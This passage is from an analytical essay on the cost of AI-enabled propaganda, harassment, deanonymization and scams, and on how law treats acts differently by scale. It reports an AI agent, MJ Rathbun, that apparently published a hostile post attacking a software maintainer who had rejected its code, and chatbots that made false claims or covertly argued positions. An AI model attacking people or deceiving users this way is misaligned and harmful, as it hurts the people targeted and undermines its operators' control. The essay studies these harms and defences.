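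An average shift of 10 points could mean that one person in ten switched sides completely or that everyone became slightly less sure, so it doesn't show how many people changed their minds. According to News Central TV's *AI Chatbots Can Sway Voters, Studies Find*, about 1 in 25 Americans and 1 in 10 Canadians and Poles reported a different voting intention after talking to a chatbot. If a third of the American changes lasted and conversations cost $3.68 each, a changed vote for president would cost about $276, nearly four times as much as a changed view on college fees.

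The three teams found that the effect fades at similar rates. About 38% of it was left after five weeks in Chen's experiment, 36 to 42% after a month in the British one, and a third after a month in the American one. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) has the longest follow-up. An effect of 12.9 points had shrunk to 1.9 when participants were contacted again five to ten months later. If Chen's 13-point effect faded at that rate, changing one mind for most of a year would cost about $200. A propagandist does better to wait until shortly before the vote, although advertising usually costs more then.

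The same 2026 experiments matched AI against skilled people, including debaters who had reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition. AI moved opinion 4.6 points further than the debaters. It wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while they wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited the AI to human reply length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had trained against it. AI also raised more money for Save the Children than professional fundraisers, but neither had a detectable effect on a new donation decision four and a half months later. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) likewise reports sizeable effects on behaviour.

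### Persuasion and accuracy

In the 2025 British study, chatbots persuaded more people when they made more factual claims, but more of those claims were false. When the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was told to use facts, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% otherwise. Combining the most persuasive model, instructions and training would have moved opinion by an estimated 15.9 points. About 30% of the claims would have been inaccurate, compared with an average of 16%. In the election experiments, chatbots that supported right-leaning candidates made more false claims in all three countries.

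The falsehoods are probably a by-product of the model's effort to supply evidence. When Hackenburg and colleagues told a model to invent information, it made more false claims but persuaded no more people. In Scientific American's *AI Chatbots Are Shockingly Good at Political Persuasion*, David Rand, who co-wrote both the British and the election studies, said that a model "has to start grasping at straws" when it runs out of good evidence.

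An honest campaign would have to check the chatbot's claims or accept a less persuasive chatbot, but a dishonest one can leave false claims in because listeners rarely notice them. In the 2026 experiments, the share of false claims in a conversation had almost no correlation (0.05) with people's sense that their partner had lied.

Cheap conversation also lets a propagandist use more computing power to make each reply more persuasive. In the British study, a second model scored at least 12 possible replies at each turn and picked the most promising. This raised the effect of a small open-weight model from about 6 points to 9, at least as much as a far larger commercial model achieved. If the method raised c2 in Chen's example twelvefold, from 5 cents to 60, and raised s by half, the cost per changed mind would fall from $74 to $56, because the extra 55 cents is small compared with the $3.63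 it costs to reach each person.

### Whether chatbots beat ordinary campaigning

Chen and colleagues estimate that persuading one voter costs $48 to $74 with a chatbot, compared with $100 with ordinary video advertising. The chatbot cost was $74 when people were recruited through ads that offered no payment, $53 when they were offered a $1 gift card to chat, and $48 when they were recruited through Prolific, a site for paid survey participants.

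The comparison depends heavily on how much weaker persuasion is outside an experiment. The researchers asked 12 experts how much of a video ad's measured effect would remain when the ad ran on YouTube. The median answer was 14%, but they used the lowest answer, 1%. At 1%, an ad persuades one voter per 2,000 viewers, which costs $100 per persuaded voter at $50 per thousand views. At 14%, ordinary ads would cost about $7 per persuaded voter, a tenth as much as the chatbot.

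They also assumed that chatbots would lose none of their effect, although transcripts suggested that paid participants were more persuadable or more willing to engage than people who came through the Meta ads. If chatbots also kept only 14% of their effect, each changed mind would cost about $526 with the unpaid ads. The study usefully measures k, but it can't establish that chatbots are cheaper than advertising.

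It is also hard to get large numbers of people to talk to a chatbot. Prolific had about 110,000 active American users, enough for about 5,500 votes. Of the 8,253 people who saw the gift-card ad, 73 sent the chatbot at least two messages. At that rate, showing the ad to 130 million adults would produce 1.1 million conversations and 57,000 votes.

### The captive audience

In almost all the experiments, researchers paid people to discuss politics with a chatbot, and participants in the election studies knew that it would try to persuade them (Nature Asia, *Artificial intelligence*, 2025). An attacker has to find people who will talk without being paid. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) provides the best evidence on how much this matters.

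For four weeks before the test began, 3,160 registered voters used a chatbot service built for the study. Over the next eight weeks, one group's chatbot secretly argued against each user's view on universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject fitted naturally into the conversation. Two other groups used an ordinary chatbot, and users in one of those groups then had a single openly persuasive conversation.

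| | Eight weeks of stealth | One open conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Shift in opinion (standard deviations) | 0.034 | 0.36 |
| Change in support for a $1,500 monthly payment | 1 point | 21 points |
| Typical length of the argument | 54 words per conversation | 212 words |

The 1-point change could be due to chance. The stealth chatbot rarely had an opening to bring up basic income, and did so in only about 3.4% of conversations. After five weeks it had raised the subject with only a third of its users, so the researchers added an economics news story and suggested topics for all groups. By the end, 40% of the stealth group had not encountered the subject, even though the researchers paid participants to have at least ten conversations a week.

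The chatbot rarely delivered its assigned argument, but that explains only part of the weak result. Even among users who did receive it, as a passing remark in a chat about household bills, the estimated effect was 0.068 standard deviations, about a fifth of the effect of the sustained argument in the open conversation.

The experiment simulates a company that secretly changes its own chatbot. The company pays almost nothing for k because its users already use the chatbot, but it risks losing them. Participants in the stealth group rated the chatbot as more biased and were less willing to recommend it or keep using it. A more forceful attempt would be easier to notice. In May 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok began inserting claims about "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about baseball and sinus treatments, and the press quickly reported it.

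Outsiders can't rely on an existing audience of chatbot users, and few people seek out political conversation. Velez and colleagues cite an analysis that found elections or voting came up in about 0.5% of American conversations with Claude in late September 2026, weeks before the midterms. Their results therefore support the captive-audience objection for conversations between one person and one chatbot, but they don't show what a large number of fake people could do in places where people already discuss politics.

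### Many fake people instead of one chatbot

Early work on AI propaganda was about the cost of writing. Musser (2023), in *A Cost Analysis of Generative Language Models and Influence Operations*, modelled a propagandist who uses a language model to draft posts and discards the bad ones. The propagandist saved money even if only about a quarter of the drafts were usable, and a very reliable language model could cut the cost of content by up to 70%. The saving on the whole operation is smaller because content is only part of the budget. If writing made up a fifth of the costs (an invented share), a 70% saving on writing would lower the total by 14%.

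Networks of fake accounts could also lower k. An account that replies in a busy political thread already has readers, so it doesn't need to persuade anyone to start a conversation. Other accounts can agree with it and make a rare opinion look common.

Suppose an operation buys 1,000 accounts at $1 each and every account posts 100 replies before the platform removes it. If AI writes each reply for 1 cent and 20 different people read it, the operation spends $2,000 and reaches 2 million people, or $1 per thousand. It would then need to persuade 1 reader in 100,000 to match the $100 per voter that Chen and colleagues estimated for video ads. A video ad that costs $50 per thousand viewers has to persuade 1 in 2,000 to reach the same figure.

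People paid $2 an hour and taking a minute per reply could run the same network for about $4,300, so AI roughly halves the cost. The cost depends more on how long accounts last. If the platform removes each one after ten replies, the AI-run operation needs 10,000 accounts and spends $11,000. The number of readers is also a guess, and many replies from new accounts may have none.

Operations uncovered in 2026 provide only a partial test. Between December 2025 and August 2026, Anthropic disrupted influence operations that used Claude, and state propaganda institutions were among the groups it caught misusing its models. Hackenburg and colleagues write that campaigns and covert operations reportedly now use AI for two-way text conversations with the public. Propagandists evidently find the technology useful, but a state agency might adopt it just to save on wages, and its use alone doesn't show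 that it changed anyone's mind. Anthropic also selects its most notable cases to report, so they don't show how common such operations are.

The Chinese dating-app network described in the previous section is better evidence about attention, because it shows that fake people can draw thousands of real ones into conversation when they offer something those people want. The users had come for companionship, though, and nobody tried to change their politics. A propagandist could befriend people first and bring up politics later, but would then have the same problem as Velez's stealth chatbot, which had to find natural openings and use them without arousing suspicion.

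The evidence so far gives little reason to expect cheap one-to-one chats to swing an election by themselves. Coordinated accounts are more worrying in theory because they can reach people cheaply, but the threat depends on how much they persuade each reader, which nobody has measured.

### What AI companies' thresholds leave out

Large AI companies publish frameworks that define which abilities would make a model dangerous enough to need extra safeguards. OpenAI at first tracked persuasion alongside cybersecurity, model autonomy, and threats such as biological and nuclear weapons. It dropped persuasion in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), arguing that the risk did not meet its definition of severe harm and needed society-wide solutions. The blogger thezvi called that argument "entirely unpersuasive" in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*. Shyam Krishna of RAND Europe, a research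 institute, told Fortune (2025) that OpenAI might now be treating persuasion as a matter for society and regulators.

OpenAI has since returned to the subject in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet Californian and European rules. The framework lists "harmful manipulation" as one of four systemic risks and explicitly includes influence operations and election interference. But OpenAI calls its approach exploratory and sets no danger levels for manipulation, though it does for the other three risks. It prefers to monitor how people use a model after release rather than test the model's persuasiveness beforehand.

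Google DeepMind (2025) took the opposite route that September by adding a threshold for harmful manipulation. The threshold remains in the current version, Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), where it is also classed as exploratory. A model reaches it if the model can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in high-stakes situations "over the course of interactions with the model", and severe harm could reasonably result. In the tests that Google DeepMind (2026) describes, researchers measure participants' attitudes before and after they interact with either a model or non-AI material.

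Such a test estimates s for one person in one session. The number of changed minds also depends on how many people the attacker reaches, which varies far more than s does. In the invented network above, 1 reader in 100,000 changes their mind, so with $200,000 and enough new readers, the network would change 2,000 minds. No feasible test would detect an effect that small. On a yes-or-no question, an experiment would need about 39 billion people in each group to detect it by the usual statistical standards.

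Google's wording also doesn't cover fake crowds well, because someone who reads a thread in which 50 AI accounts agree with one another may never interact with the model. Testing one chatbot on one person can't show whether apparent agreement among 50 accounts is more convincing than a single argument. Google considers the scale of a release and past misuse when it judges safeguards, but it requires that assessment only for models that have already reached a threshold.

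OpenAI's preference for monitoring makes more sense for harm of this kind, because a company can see thousands of similar requests coming from linked accounts. However, OpenAI's example of severe harm is a single incident that causes a billion dollars in damage or more than 50 deaths. A $70 delivery scam would need over 14 million victims to reach a billion dollars, and so many separate thefts might not count as one incident.

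Monitoring also covers only the company's own service. Musser found that monitoring adds little to a propagandist's costs when open-weight models are available. When an operation uses one of these models, the social networks where it posts are best placed to notice the volume of posts.

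## Harassment when effort no longer limits it

Someone who sends threats to an ex-partner usually gains no money from them, so the profit condition can't show when they will stop. Apart from fear of arrest, harassers stop when they run out of money, time or interest. A budget model covers the first two:

**hostile acts possible = the smaller of (money available ÷ money per act) and (time available ÷ time per act)**

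### One evening's work

Suppose a harasser has three hours and $20 to spend one evening (all numbers here are invented). Writing and sending a message by hand takes two minutes, so the harasser has time for 90. If AI agents do the work, the harasser spends half an hour giving them instructions. After that, each message takes none of the harasser's time and costs a tenth of a cent to write. Either way, the harasser needs accounts, which cost $1 each and last until the platform closes them.

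| Messages per account before it closes | Messages sent by hand | Messages sent by AI agents |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 90 | About 10,000 |
| 20 | 90 | About 390 |
| 5 | 90 | About 100 |
| 2 | 40 | About 40 |

When accounts stay open, the agents send a hundred times as many messages as the harasser would alone, because the limit is money rather than time. When the platform closes each account after two messages, the agents send no more than the harasser would, though they save him or her 50 minutes. Account verification has a similar effect by making each account more expensive.

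Being able to send more messages to one target may be the least important change. The thousandth insult probably hurts less than the first, and a determined person could always send enough to do harm. Stalking laws generally require repeated conduct, but that needn't mean thousands of messages. The US Department of Justice's *Massachusetts Man Arrested for Cyberstalking* (2026) describes a man who allegedly called or texted a former political adviser more than 40 times in under two months, which would take roughly an hour and a half at two minutes each.

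AI also lets one harasser pursue more people, since time spent on one target no longer leaves less for the others. And it opens harassment to people who would never have made the effort. Suppose an online argument angers 10,000 people, of whom five would spend an evening punishing an opponent and 200 would spend two minutes. The five send 450 messages by hand. If two minutes is enough to instruct an agent, and each of the 200 has it send only ten messages from an account they already own, the target receives 2,000. Strict limits on each account do little to prevent this because each one sends so few messages.

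### Chatbots that impersonated a victim

James Florence, a computer specialist from Massachusetts, had the time and patience to harass people by hand. Between 2008 and 2024 he stalked more than a dozen women, using 62 accounts on nearly 30 platforms, according to the US Department of Justice's *Serial Cyberstalker Who Terrorized Women for 16 Years Sentenced to Nine Years* (2025). He broke into their accounts, altered photographs to make the women look naked, and published the pictures with their names and addresses. He pleaded guilty to seven counts of cyberstalking and one of possessing child sexual abuse images, and was sentenced to nine years in prison.

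Florence began using AI chatbots late in the campaign. In the US Department of Justice's *Agreed Upon Statement of Facts* (2025), he admits that between about September 2023 and July 2024 he created at least three chatbots on two platforms, using one victim's name, picture and personal details. The chatbots posed as her in sexual conversations with strangers. If a user asked where she lived, a chatbot could give her real address and invite the user over.

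Florence chose the victim, collected the information and set up the profiles himself, and automated only the conversations. He had impersonated the same woman in a Craigslist advertisement in 2017, when he would have had to answer any replies himself. A chatbot can talk to many strangers at once, and those who then contact the victim use their own time and accounts. In the budget model, their messages use none of the harasser's budget.

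The woman received dozens of distressing messages and calls from strangers. It is unclear how many came from people who had talked to a chatbot, because Florence had also posted the woman's details on at least 15 websites. He used at least 30 accounts against her, so the chatbots were a small part of what he did.

AI has probably changed Florence's campaign less than it has changed the effort needed to make fake images. He was already putting victims' faces on other women's bodies in 2011, which took time and some skill. Hotline.ie's *How Online Harassment Shaped the Internet* points out that AI tools now let anyone do this with ordinary photographs. WSB-TV's *Man indicted in AI-fueled cyberstalking scheme targeting Georgia college student* (2026) describes a federal case in which a man allegedly harassed a student for months with fake accounts, racist messages and AI-generated nude images.

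Better images can also make each message more harmful, which a count of messages doesn't capture. *Generative AI-powered threats and harassment are becoming more traumatising* (Hsu, 2025) describes an experienced internet activist who was traumatised by pictures of herself hanging from a noose and on fire.

### Hoax emergency calls for $50

Swatting means reporting a false emergency to send armed police to someone's home, school or workplace. Alan Filion, a California teenager, made more than 375 swatting and threat calls between August 2022 and January 2024, according to the US Department of Justice's *California Teenager Sentenced to 48 Months in Prison for Nationwide Swatting Spree*. The department's charging document, *Information* (2024), lists "Torswats" among his online names.

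Before Filion's arrest, Vice's *A Computer Generated Swatting Service Is Causing Havoc Across America* reported that Torswats advertised school closures for $75 and, for $50, having police handcuff someone and search the house. At those prices, all 375 of his calls would have brought in about $19,000 to $28,000, but he made some of them for fun, so the real total was probably lower. His four-year sentence amounts to about four days in prison per call.

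Torswats automated only the voice, which disguised the caller. Torswats had posted at least 35 recordings, and all but two seemed to use synthetic speech. Vice could not establish whether AI or some other speech software produced it. The voice answered dispatchers' questions almost in real time, so a person was apparently still attending to every call and deciding what it should say.

Filion probably had time to make more calls, however. Longreads describes him making dozens within 24 hours, aiming at a school in every county of Washington state, but he averaged about five a week over the whole period.

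The service saved more effort for its customers than for Filion. The profit condition applies to him, since he sold the calls, but a customer could be someone with a grudge who was willing to spend $50. Police in Iowa charged a 16-year-old who had allegedly ordered threats against a high school. Customers didn't need to deceive a dispatcher or know how to hide a phone number, so hiring a specialist can bring in new harassers just as automation can. Automated calls might lower the price, since an AI agent can talk on the phone for cents a minute. But part of the $50 presumably compensated Filion for the risk of prison, which automation does not remove.

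### An attack on a software maintainer

In February 2026, an AI agent called MJ Rathbun published a 1,100-word post on its website attacking Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer of matplotlib, a popular Python library for drawing charts. The agent ran on OpenClaw, software that lets a language model act on the internet for days at a time. According to PC Gamer's *A human software engineer rejected an AI agent's code change request*, Shambaugh had rejected the agent's change to matplotlib's code because the task was open only to human contributors. The post accused him of "gatekeeping".

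Shambaugh analysed the agent's public activity in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (The Shamblog), one of several posts he wrote about the episode. The agent had worked day and night for 59 hours and published the attack eight hours in. The person running it later came forward anonymously, and The Shamblog published their account. They had told the agent to fix bugs in scientific software and blog about its work, and said they had neither ordered the attack nor read it beforehand. Its personality file told it to have strong opinions and not to back down, but also not to be an asshole. Their guidance was usually five to ten words long. When the agent reported the angry reaction, they told it to "act more professional", and they left it running for six days after the attack.

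Shambaugh thinks there is a 75% chance that the agent acted without instructions, a 20% chance that the operator ordered or approved the attack, and a 5% chance that a human was posing as an AI. The 59-hour run of activity is good evidence that software was at work, but the operator could have sent an order at any point during it, and nobody can check an anonymous account. 404 Media's *Ars Technica Pulls Article With AI Fabricated Quotes About AI Generated Article* calls MJ Rathbun an "alleged" agent and notes that humans were behind much of the activity on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents.

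If the operator's account is true, the attack took none of their time and nobody set out to harass Shambaugh. The budget model assumes that a person chooses the target, so it would miss cases like this one. Shambaugh spent hours that day writing a rebuttal. He was unusually well prepared, since he knew how such agents worked and had already removed his personal details from data brokers' files.

### Finding out who someone is

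Florence knew his victims, and Shambaugh worked under his own name. To attack an anonymous critic, a person first has to identify them. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) measured the cost of having an AI agent do this. They tested the agent on 338 users of Hacker News, a technology forum, whose profiles had linked to their LinkedIn pages. Before the test, they removed names, links and other direct identifiers.

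The agent correctly identified 226 people (67%), named the wrong person in 25 cases and gave no answer for nearly all the rest. Each search cost $1 to $4, so a correct identification cost about $1.50 to $6. The same work could take a human investigator hours.

Suppose that in the invented evening, identifying one person by hand takes 50 minutes and sending five messages takes another ten. The harasser can then attack three people in three hours. With agents, and accounts that last for 20 messages, $20 covers about 3 to 11 people at the success rate in the test. That is a modest gain for one evening, but it takes very little of the harasser's time, so someone with more money could repeat it every day.

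The 67% is probably too high for people who are trying to hide, since everyone in the test had once linked their account to their real name. Lermen and colleagues also tried the agent on 33 partly redacted interviews with scientists. By the researchers' own judgement, it identified nine correctly and two wrongly. At the same price per search, each correct answer would have cost about $4 to $15.

They argue that the rate of wrong guesses should be no higher for harder targets, but a larger share of the answers could still be wrong. The Hacker News agent guessed wrongly for about 7% of profiles. If that rate held for people who were better hidden, and the agent correctly identified only 10% of them, more than four in ten of its answers would name the wrong person. A fraudster loses money by targeting the wrong person, but when a harasser does so, the misidentified person suffers, so a careless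 harasser has little reason to check.

A stalker may start with a name and look for the person's anonymous account. Lermen and colleagues searched about 89,000 Hacker News accounts for those of 987 known people. They found 45% of those people's accounts, and 99% of their matches were correct. An older matching technique found 0.1%.

AI agents have a smaller advantage over older techniques for identifying people when the data are already in tables. In *From Weak Cues to Real Identities*, Ko, Jeong and colleagues (2026) report that AI agents identified 79.2% of people from very sparse Netflix film ratings, compared with 56% for a conventional method. The larger change is that software can now identify people from ordinary posts, which used to require a patient human reader.

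### Blocking and filtering

Defenders can automate too. As University of Michigan's *Protecting People Online* notes, no human workforce could review the billions of posts published each day, but software can flag threats and abuse. Consumer Reports' *Digital Harassment Treating Online Abuse Like Spam* examines a filter that recipients control. It would move suspected abuse into a separate folder, which the recipient could look at or ignore.

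Suppose a journalist receives 900 ordinary messages and 100 abusive ones in a week, and a filter catches 90% of the abusive messages and wrongly holds back 5% of the ordinary ones. The journalist sees ten abusive messages instead of 100, but has to look through the held messages to find 45 ordinary ones. If AI then multiplies the abuse by ten, 100 abusive messages get through, as many as before there was a filter.

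Filtering a victim's inbox would have done little to stop the original acts in the three cases above, because Florence's chatbots talked to strangers, Filion called the police, and the attack on Shambaugh appeared on a public website. A filter could have caught some of the messages that strangers later sent to Florence's victim, but it could not have stopped one of those strangers from going to her address.

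AI companies can sometimes notice harassment before the platforms do. Colton (2026), in *Man Flagged by ChatGPT Pleads Guilty in Stalking Case*, reports on one such case in Florida. Safeguards are easier to avoid when the model runs on the harasser's own computer. Tan, Igarashi and Echizen (2026), in *Agentic Relationship Harm*, asked a small open-weight model for help with manipulating another person. It gave harmful help in 6 of 20 longer exchanges, and in none once they added a filter designed for this kind of abuse, but a harasser running the model could leave that filter out.

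### How much harassment AI has added

The available counts show heavy use of AI tools, but not how much additional harassment has resulted. Hotline.ie reports that xAI's Grok produced about three million sexualised images in 11 days around the start of 2026, or more than 270,000 a day, and that about 23,000 of the images appeared to depict children. These figures don't show how many real people the images depicted or how many of the images people used for harassment.

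A reader of The Shamblog commented that they had to delete a social media page after a stalker sent 300 bots to insult them. If true, this would be a clear example of more messages being sent to one target, but the comment is unverified, and one case can't show how common such attacks are.

A tenfold rise in abusive messages could come from the same few harassers sending more, or from many new people sending a little. Blocking the worst offenders would work much better in the first case. To tell which is happening, researchers would have to count harassers and targets as well as messages, and compare the counts with those from before AI tools became common. Surveys of victims can help estimate the number of targets, but many victims can't tell whether a person or a program wrote to them, or whether 30 accounts belong to 30 people.

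## When the law treats the same act differently because of its scale

American police may follow a car through public streets without a warrant. In 2005, investigators attached a GPS device to a car used by Antoine Jones, a suspected drug trafficker, and recorded its movements for 28 days without a valid warrant. In *United States v. Jones* (2012), all nine U.S. Supreme Court justices agreed that this was a search under the Fourth Amendment, which bans unreasonable searches by the government. Five relied on the physical act of attaching the device. An overlapping group of five thought that four weeks of GPS tracking was a search in itself, although a short period might not have been.

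In *United States v. Knotts* (1983), the Court had ruled for police who hid a radio beeper in a container of chloroform to help them follow a car from Minnesota to Wisconsin. It held that a driver on public roads has no reasonable expectation of privacy. In his *Jones* opinion, Justice Samuel Alito explained the difference largely by cost. Watching a car constantly for four weeks used to take a large team, several vehicles and perhaps aircraft, so police did it only in unusually important cases. Alito wrote that tracking Jones had become a search before the four weeks were up, but did not say when.

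The same reasoning might justify treating a million AI-run conversations differently from a single one, even if each is lawful.

### Protection by expense

*Structural Rights in Privacy* (Surden, 2007) had already offered a general account of such cases. The threat of legal punishment discourages conduct, and so do physical barriers such as fences that are hard to climb. Some barriers exist by accident. Paper court files often contain bank details and social security numbers, but finding them once meant visiting a records office, asking a clerk for the files and reading thousands of pages. When courts put searchable files online, people lost that protection even though no legislature had voted to remove it.

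Surden calls the loss of a protective cost barrier a "rights-shift" and compares it to the repeal of a privacy law. Legislators rarely think about a barrier while it works, so the absence of a law against the conduct it blocked doesn't show that they meant to allow that conduct. But high costs also block harmless and useful conduct. The need to pay wages limited free tutoring as well as romance scams. Surden therefore recommends that any replacement law target the harmful conduct more precisely than the old barrier did.

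*An Equilibrium-Adjustment Theory of the Fourth Amendment* (Kerr, 2011) argues that judges have long adjusted the limits on police in response to new technology. When technology gives the police much more power, the Supreme Court tends to tighten those limits, and when it helps criminals, the Court tends to loosen them. Kerr gives cars as an example of loosening, since police usually need a warrant to search a home but can search a car for the same evidence without one. Stanford Law School's *A Path Forward for the Fourth Amendment* quotes Kerr's later claim that this approach is now "the Supreme Court's adopted methodology".

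Kerr's theory would not restrict AI scammers directly, because the Fourth Amendment limits only the government. A fraudster with an AI agent is a criminal with a new tool, so the theory would favour giving the police more freedom to investigate. Surden's account is broader because it also covers private people who take advantage of a barrier that has disappeared.

### The tenfold rule

Alito gave no figures for the cost of surveillance, but Bankston and Soltani (2014) estimated it in *Tiny Constables and the Cost of Surveillance*. They counted marginal costs such as wages, fuel and service fees, and left out equipment.

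| Method | Cost per hour over 28 days | Total for 28 days |
|---|---|---|
| Five cars following covertly | $275 | $184,800 |
| One car with a beeper | $105 | $70,760 |
| GPS device | $0.36 | $240 |
| Location data from a phone company | $0.04 to $4.17 | $30 to $2,800 |

"Tiny Constables and the Cost of Surveillance" proposes that a new surveillance technique violates a reasonable expectation of privacy if it costs at most a tenth as much as the old one. Beepers cut the cost of following a car by a factor of about 2.6, so they don't violate that expectation under this rule. GPS does, because it cut the cost by a further factor of nearly 300. The rule therefore matches the Court's result in *Knotts* and the one five justices favoured in *Jones*.

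That agreement is weak support for a factor of ten. Bankston and Soltani knew both outcomes when they chose it, and any factor from 3 to 290 would have separated the 28-day costs equally well. They call the choice "somewhat arbitrary" and defend it as easy to apply.

The result also depends on how long the surveillance lasts and which method the GPS device is compared with. The device costs $240 whether police use it for a day or a month, because most of the expense is fitting and removing it. It costs a tenth as much as following someone with five cars after about nine hours, and a tenth as much as using a beeper after about 21. Bankston and Soltani would use the beeper as the baseline because it is the previous generation of technology.

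The strongest example is the FBI, which had about 3,000 GPS trackers in use at the time of *Jones*. Following that many people covertly would have taken 15,000 agents, and the bureau employed 13,785. GPS let the bureau track more people at once than all its agents could have followed.

### From compiled records to two hours of data

A compilation of public information may not itself be public. In *U.S. Dept. of Justice v. Reporters Committee* (1989), journalists had used the Freedom of Information Act to ask the FBI for a private citizen's criminal record. Such a record summarises events that anyone might find by searching courthouses and police stations across the country. The U.S. Supreme Court held that the FBI could withhold the summary to preserve the "practical obscurity" of the scattered facts. The Court described such records as compilations of "otherwise hard-to-obtain information",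 as quoted in the Justice Department's *FOIA Update*. The ruling interpreted an exemption in the Act, so it doesn't stop a private company from compiling the same facts.

Fourth Amendment law has a related idea, which scholars call the mosaic theory. *A Shattered Looking Glass* defines it as the view that people can reasonably expect privacy in a quantity of information even if they can't expect it in the individual pieces. For example, a month of drives past a clinic may reveal an illness, even though one drive reveals little.

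In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), police investigating robberies obtained phone-company records that located a suspect's phone about 101 times a day. The Court held that obtaining seven days of these records was a search, and left open whether obtaining fewer days would also be one. It reasoned partly that police could now reconstruct anyone's past movements cheaply and almost instantly. Tokson (2020), in *The "Mosaic Theory" and the Aftermath of Carpenter*, notes that lower courts then disagreed about whether to accept the mosaic theory.

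In *Chatrie v. United States* (2026), the U.S. Supreme Court decided whether obtaining a short period of location data counts as a search, a question *Carpenter* had left open. After a bank robbery in Virginia, police obtained two hours of Okello Chatrie's location data from Google. The government argued that two hours revealed too little to count as a search. The majority replied that the Fourth Amendment applies however little information the police obtain. It added that a time limit would raise awkward questions about when a new period begins. If six hours were exempt, an officer might ask for the data from 6 a.m. to noon and then from 12:30 to 6:30 p.m. Justice Alito dissented, arguing that the majority had abandoned the distinction between brief and extended tracking.

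*Chatrie* is therefore weaker support than *Jones* for the idea that the law should treat an act differently when someone does enough of it. The majority still considered the scale of what police could search. Google's database let them choose any two hours from the past of anyone who used the service. By analogy, a law on persuasive agents might depend on how many people a system can reach and how easily, even if each person receives only a few messages.

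### Laws that count messages

Legislatures have been more willing than judges to set numerical thresholds. Under the CAN-SPAM Act of 2003, the US federal spam law, sending commercial email by deceptive methods becomes a crime above the volumes in the first row of the table. These methods include using hijacked computers, faking the email's origin, and registering accounts under false identities. Exceeding the volumes in the second row can raise the maximum sentence from one year to three, as can other factors, such as earning $5,000 in a year. Virginia's 2003 law made faking the origin of bulk email a felony above the volumes in the third row.

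| Emails must exceed | In 24 hours | In 30 days | In a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federal crime | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| Longer federal sentence | 2,500 | 25,000 | 250,000 |
| Virginia felony | 10,000 | 100,000 | 1 million |

Using three periods partly solves the problem of the count restarting, because a spammer who stops at 2,500 emails every day still exceeds the 30-day limit on day 11.

These thresholds suit campaigns that send everyone the same pitch, such as Storm's pharmacy campaign, which attempted more than 13 million emails a day. The thresholds are a poor fit for an AI agent that contacts a few dozen people and then talks to each for a month. They also cover only email, whereas much of the persuasion in scams happens on messaging and dating apps.

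Damages for illegal robocalls grow with the number of calls. The Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991 restricts calls that use an artificial or prerecorded voice without the recipient's consent. A recipient can sue for $500 per call, or up to $1,500 if the caller broke the law knowingly or willfully. In February 2024, the Federal Communications Commission ruled that AI-generated voices count as artificial under the Act. The previous month, a robocall imitating President Biden had told New Hampshire voters not to vote in the primary.

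At $500 per call, damages for 10,000 unlawful calls could reach $5 million. Few recipients sue, but if 1 in 1,000 sued and collected, the average cost would be 50 cents per call, more than a short call usually cost with Fang and colleagues' voice agent. Such damages would deter a company with assets and a known address much more than a criminal nobody can find. The Supreme Court has since held, in *McLaughlin Chiropractic v. McKesson* (2025), that trial courts need not follow the FCC's reading of the Act.

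Under the US Telephone Consumer Protection Act, a campaign volunteer can dial a voter's mobile phone by hand and read out a script without consent, but a call that uses an AI voice to read the same script generally requires the voter's consent. The rule on artificial voices doesn't cover an agent that communicates only in writing.

Harassment laws often require repeated conduct. The US federal stalking law requires a "course of conduct", which means at least two acts that show a continuing purpose. England's Protection from Harassment Act 1997 also requires conduct on at least two occasions when there is a single victim. A single serious threat can be a crime, but repetition can turn messages that would be lawful individually into an offence.

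### Which arguments apply to private persuaders

These rules rest on four arguments: that high cost was itself a protection, that many acts together reveal or do something the individual acts do not, that burdens on recipients add up, and that repetition shows intent. Judges developed some of these arguments for police surveillance, and not all of them apply equally well to private persuaders.

People did rely on the fact that conversation took someone's time. Someone who received friendly messages from a stranger every day for a month could reasonably infer that a person was spending time on them. AI removes that assurance without any change in the law, much as GPS removed the privacy of a long drive. But the need for human labor mainly restrained persuaders without money. A well-funded political party could always hire callers. Even on the Chinese dating-app network, where AI personas accounted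 for 2.36 million messages in two weeks, about 94 people could have done the same work if they kept a scam compound's hours and spent 30 seconds on each message. By contrast, the FBI could not have afforded to follow 3,000 people covertly.

The argument for judging messages together, rather than one by one, depends on where they go. Four weeks of location data form a picture of one person, but a thousand separate chats with a thousand people form no such picture, and each person experiences only one of them. The argument is much stronger when the messages converge, as when 50 fake accounts agree with one another in a thread or 200 people's agents all write to the same target. It also applies to AI agents that identify anonymous people by combining scattered posts, which is close to the problem in *Reporters Committee*. Separate chats with voters can also add up to an election result, but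 persuading voters one at a time is an ordinary part of democratic politics.

The argument that burdens add up needs the least adaptation to AI agents, because legislatures already use it against private senders. Recipients lose the same time to an unwanted message whoever sent it. The argument justifies limits on unwanted contact, but it hardly applies to persuasion that people enjoy. A user who happily spends an hour a day with a fake companion doesn't feel burdened, though they may be worse off.

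AI weakens the link between repetition and intent. Someone who types 50 abusive messages has 50 chances to stop, but someone who gives an agent one instruction may decide only once, and the agent can send all 50 within minutes. Courts could look instead at what the person told the agent to do and whether they stopped it after learning what it had done. Under that test, MJ Rathbun's operator would have to explain why they left the agent running after it attacked Scott Shambaugh. Conversely, if 200 people who have never been in touch each have an agent send one insult, the target receives 200 messages, though each person has committed only one act.

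### Applying the tenfold rule to scams

Francis and colleagues estimate that AI cuts the labour cost of a scam by more than 90%. That would satisfy the tenfold rule, since a 90% cut is a factor of ten. This is only an analogy, because Bankston and Soltani wrote their rule for police tracking, the Supreme Court did not adopt it in *Carpenter* or *Chatrie*, and the Fourth Amendment doesn't apply to scammers.

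Even as an analogy, the result depends on which costs you count. The table uses conversation costs from earlier sections. The last column adds each conversation's other costs: 50 cents for the first three rows, $5 for the month-long romance, and $3.63 in advertising for the political chat.

| Conversation | Person | AI agent | Fall in conversation cost | Fall in total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
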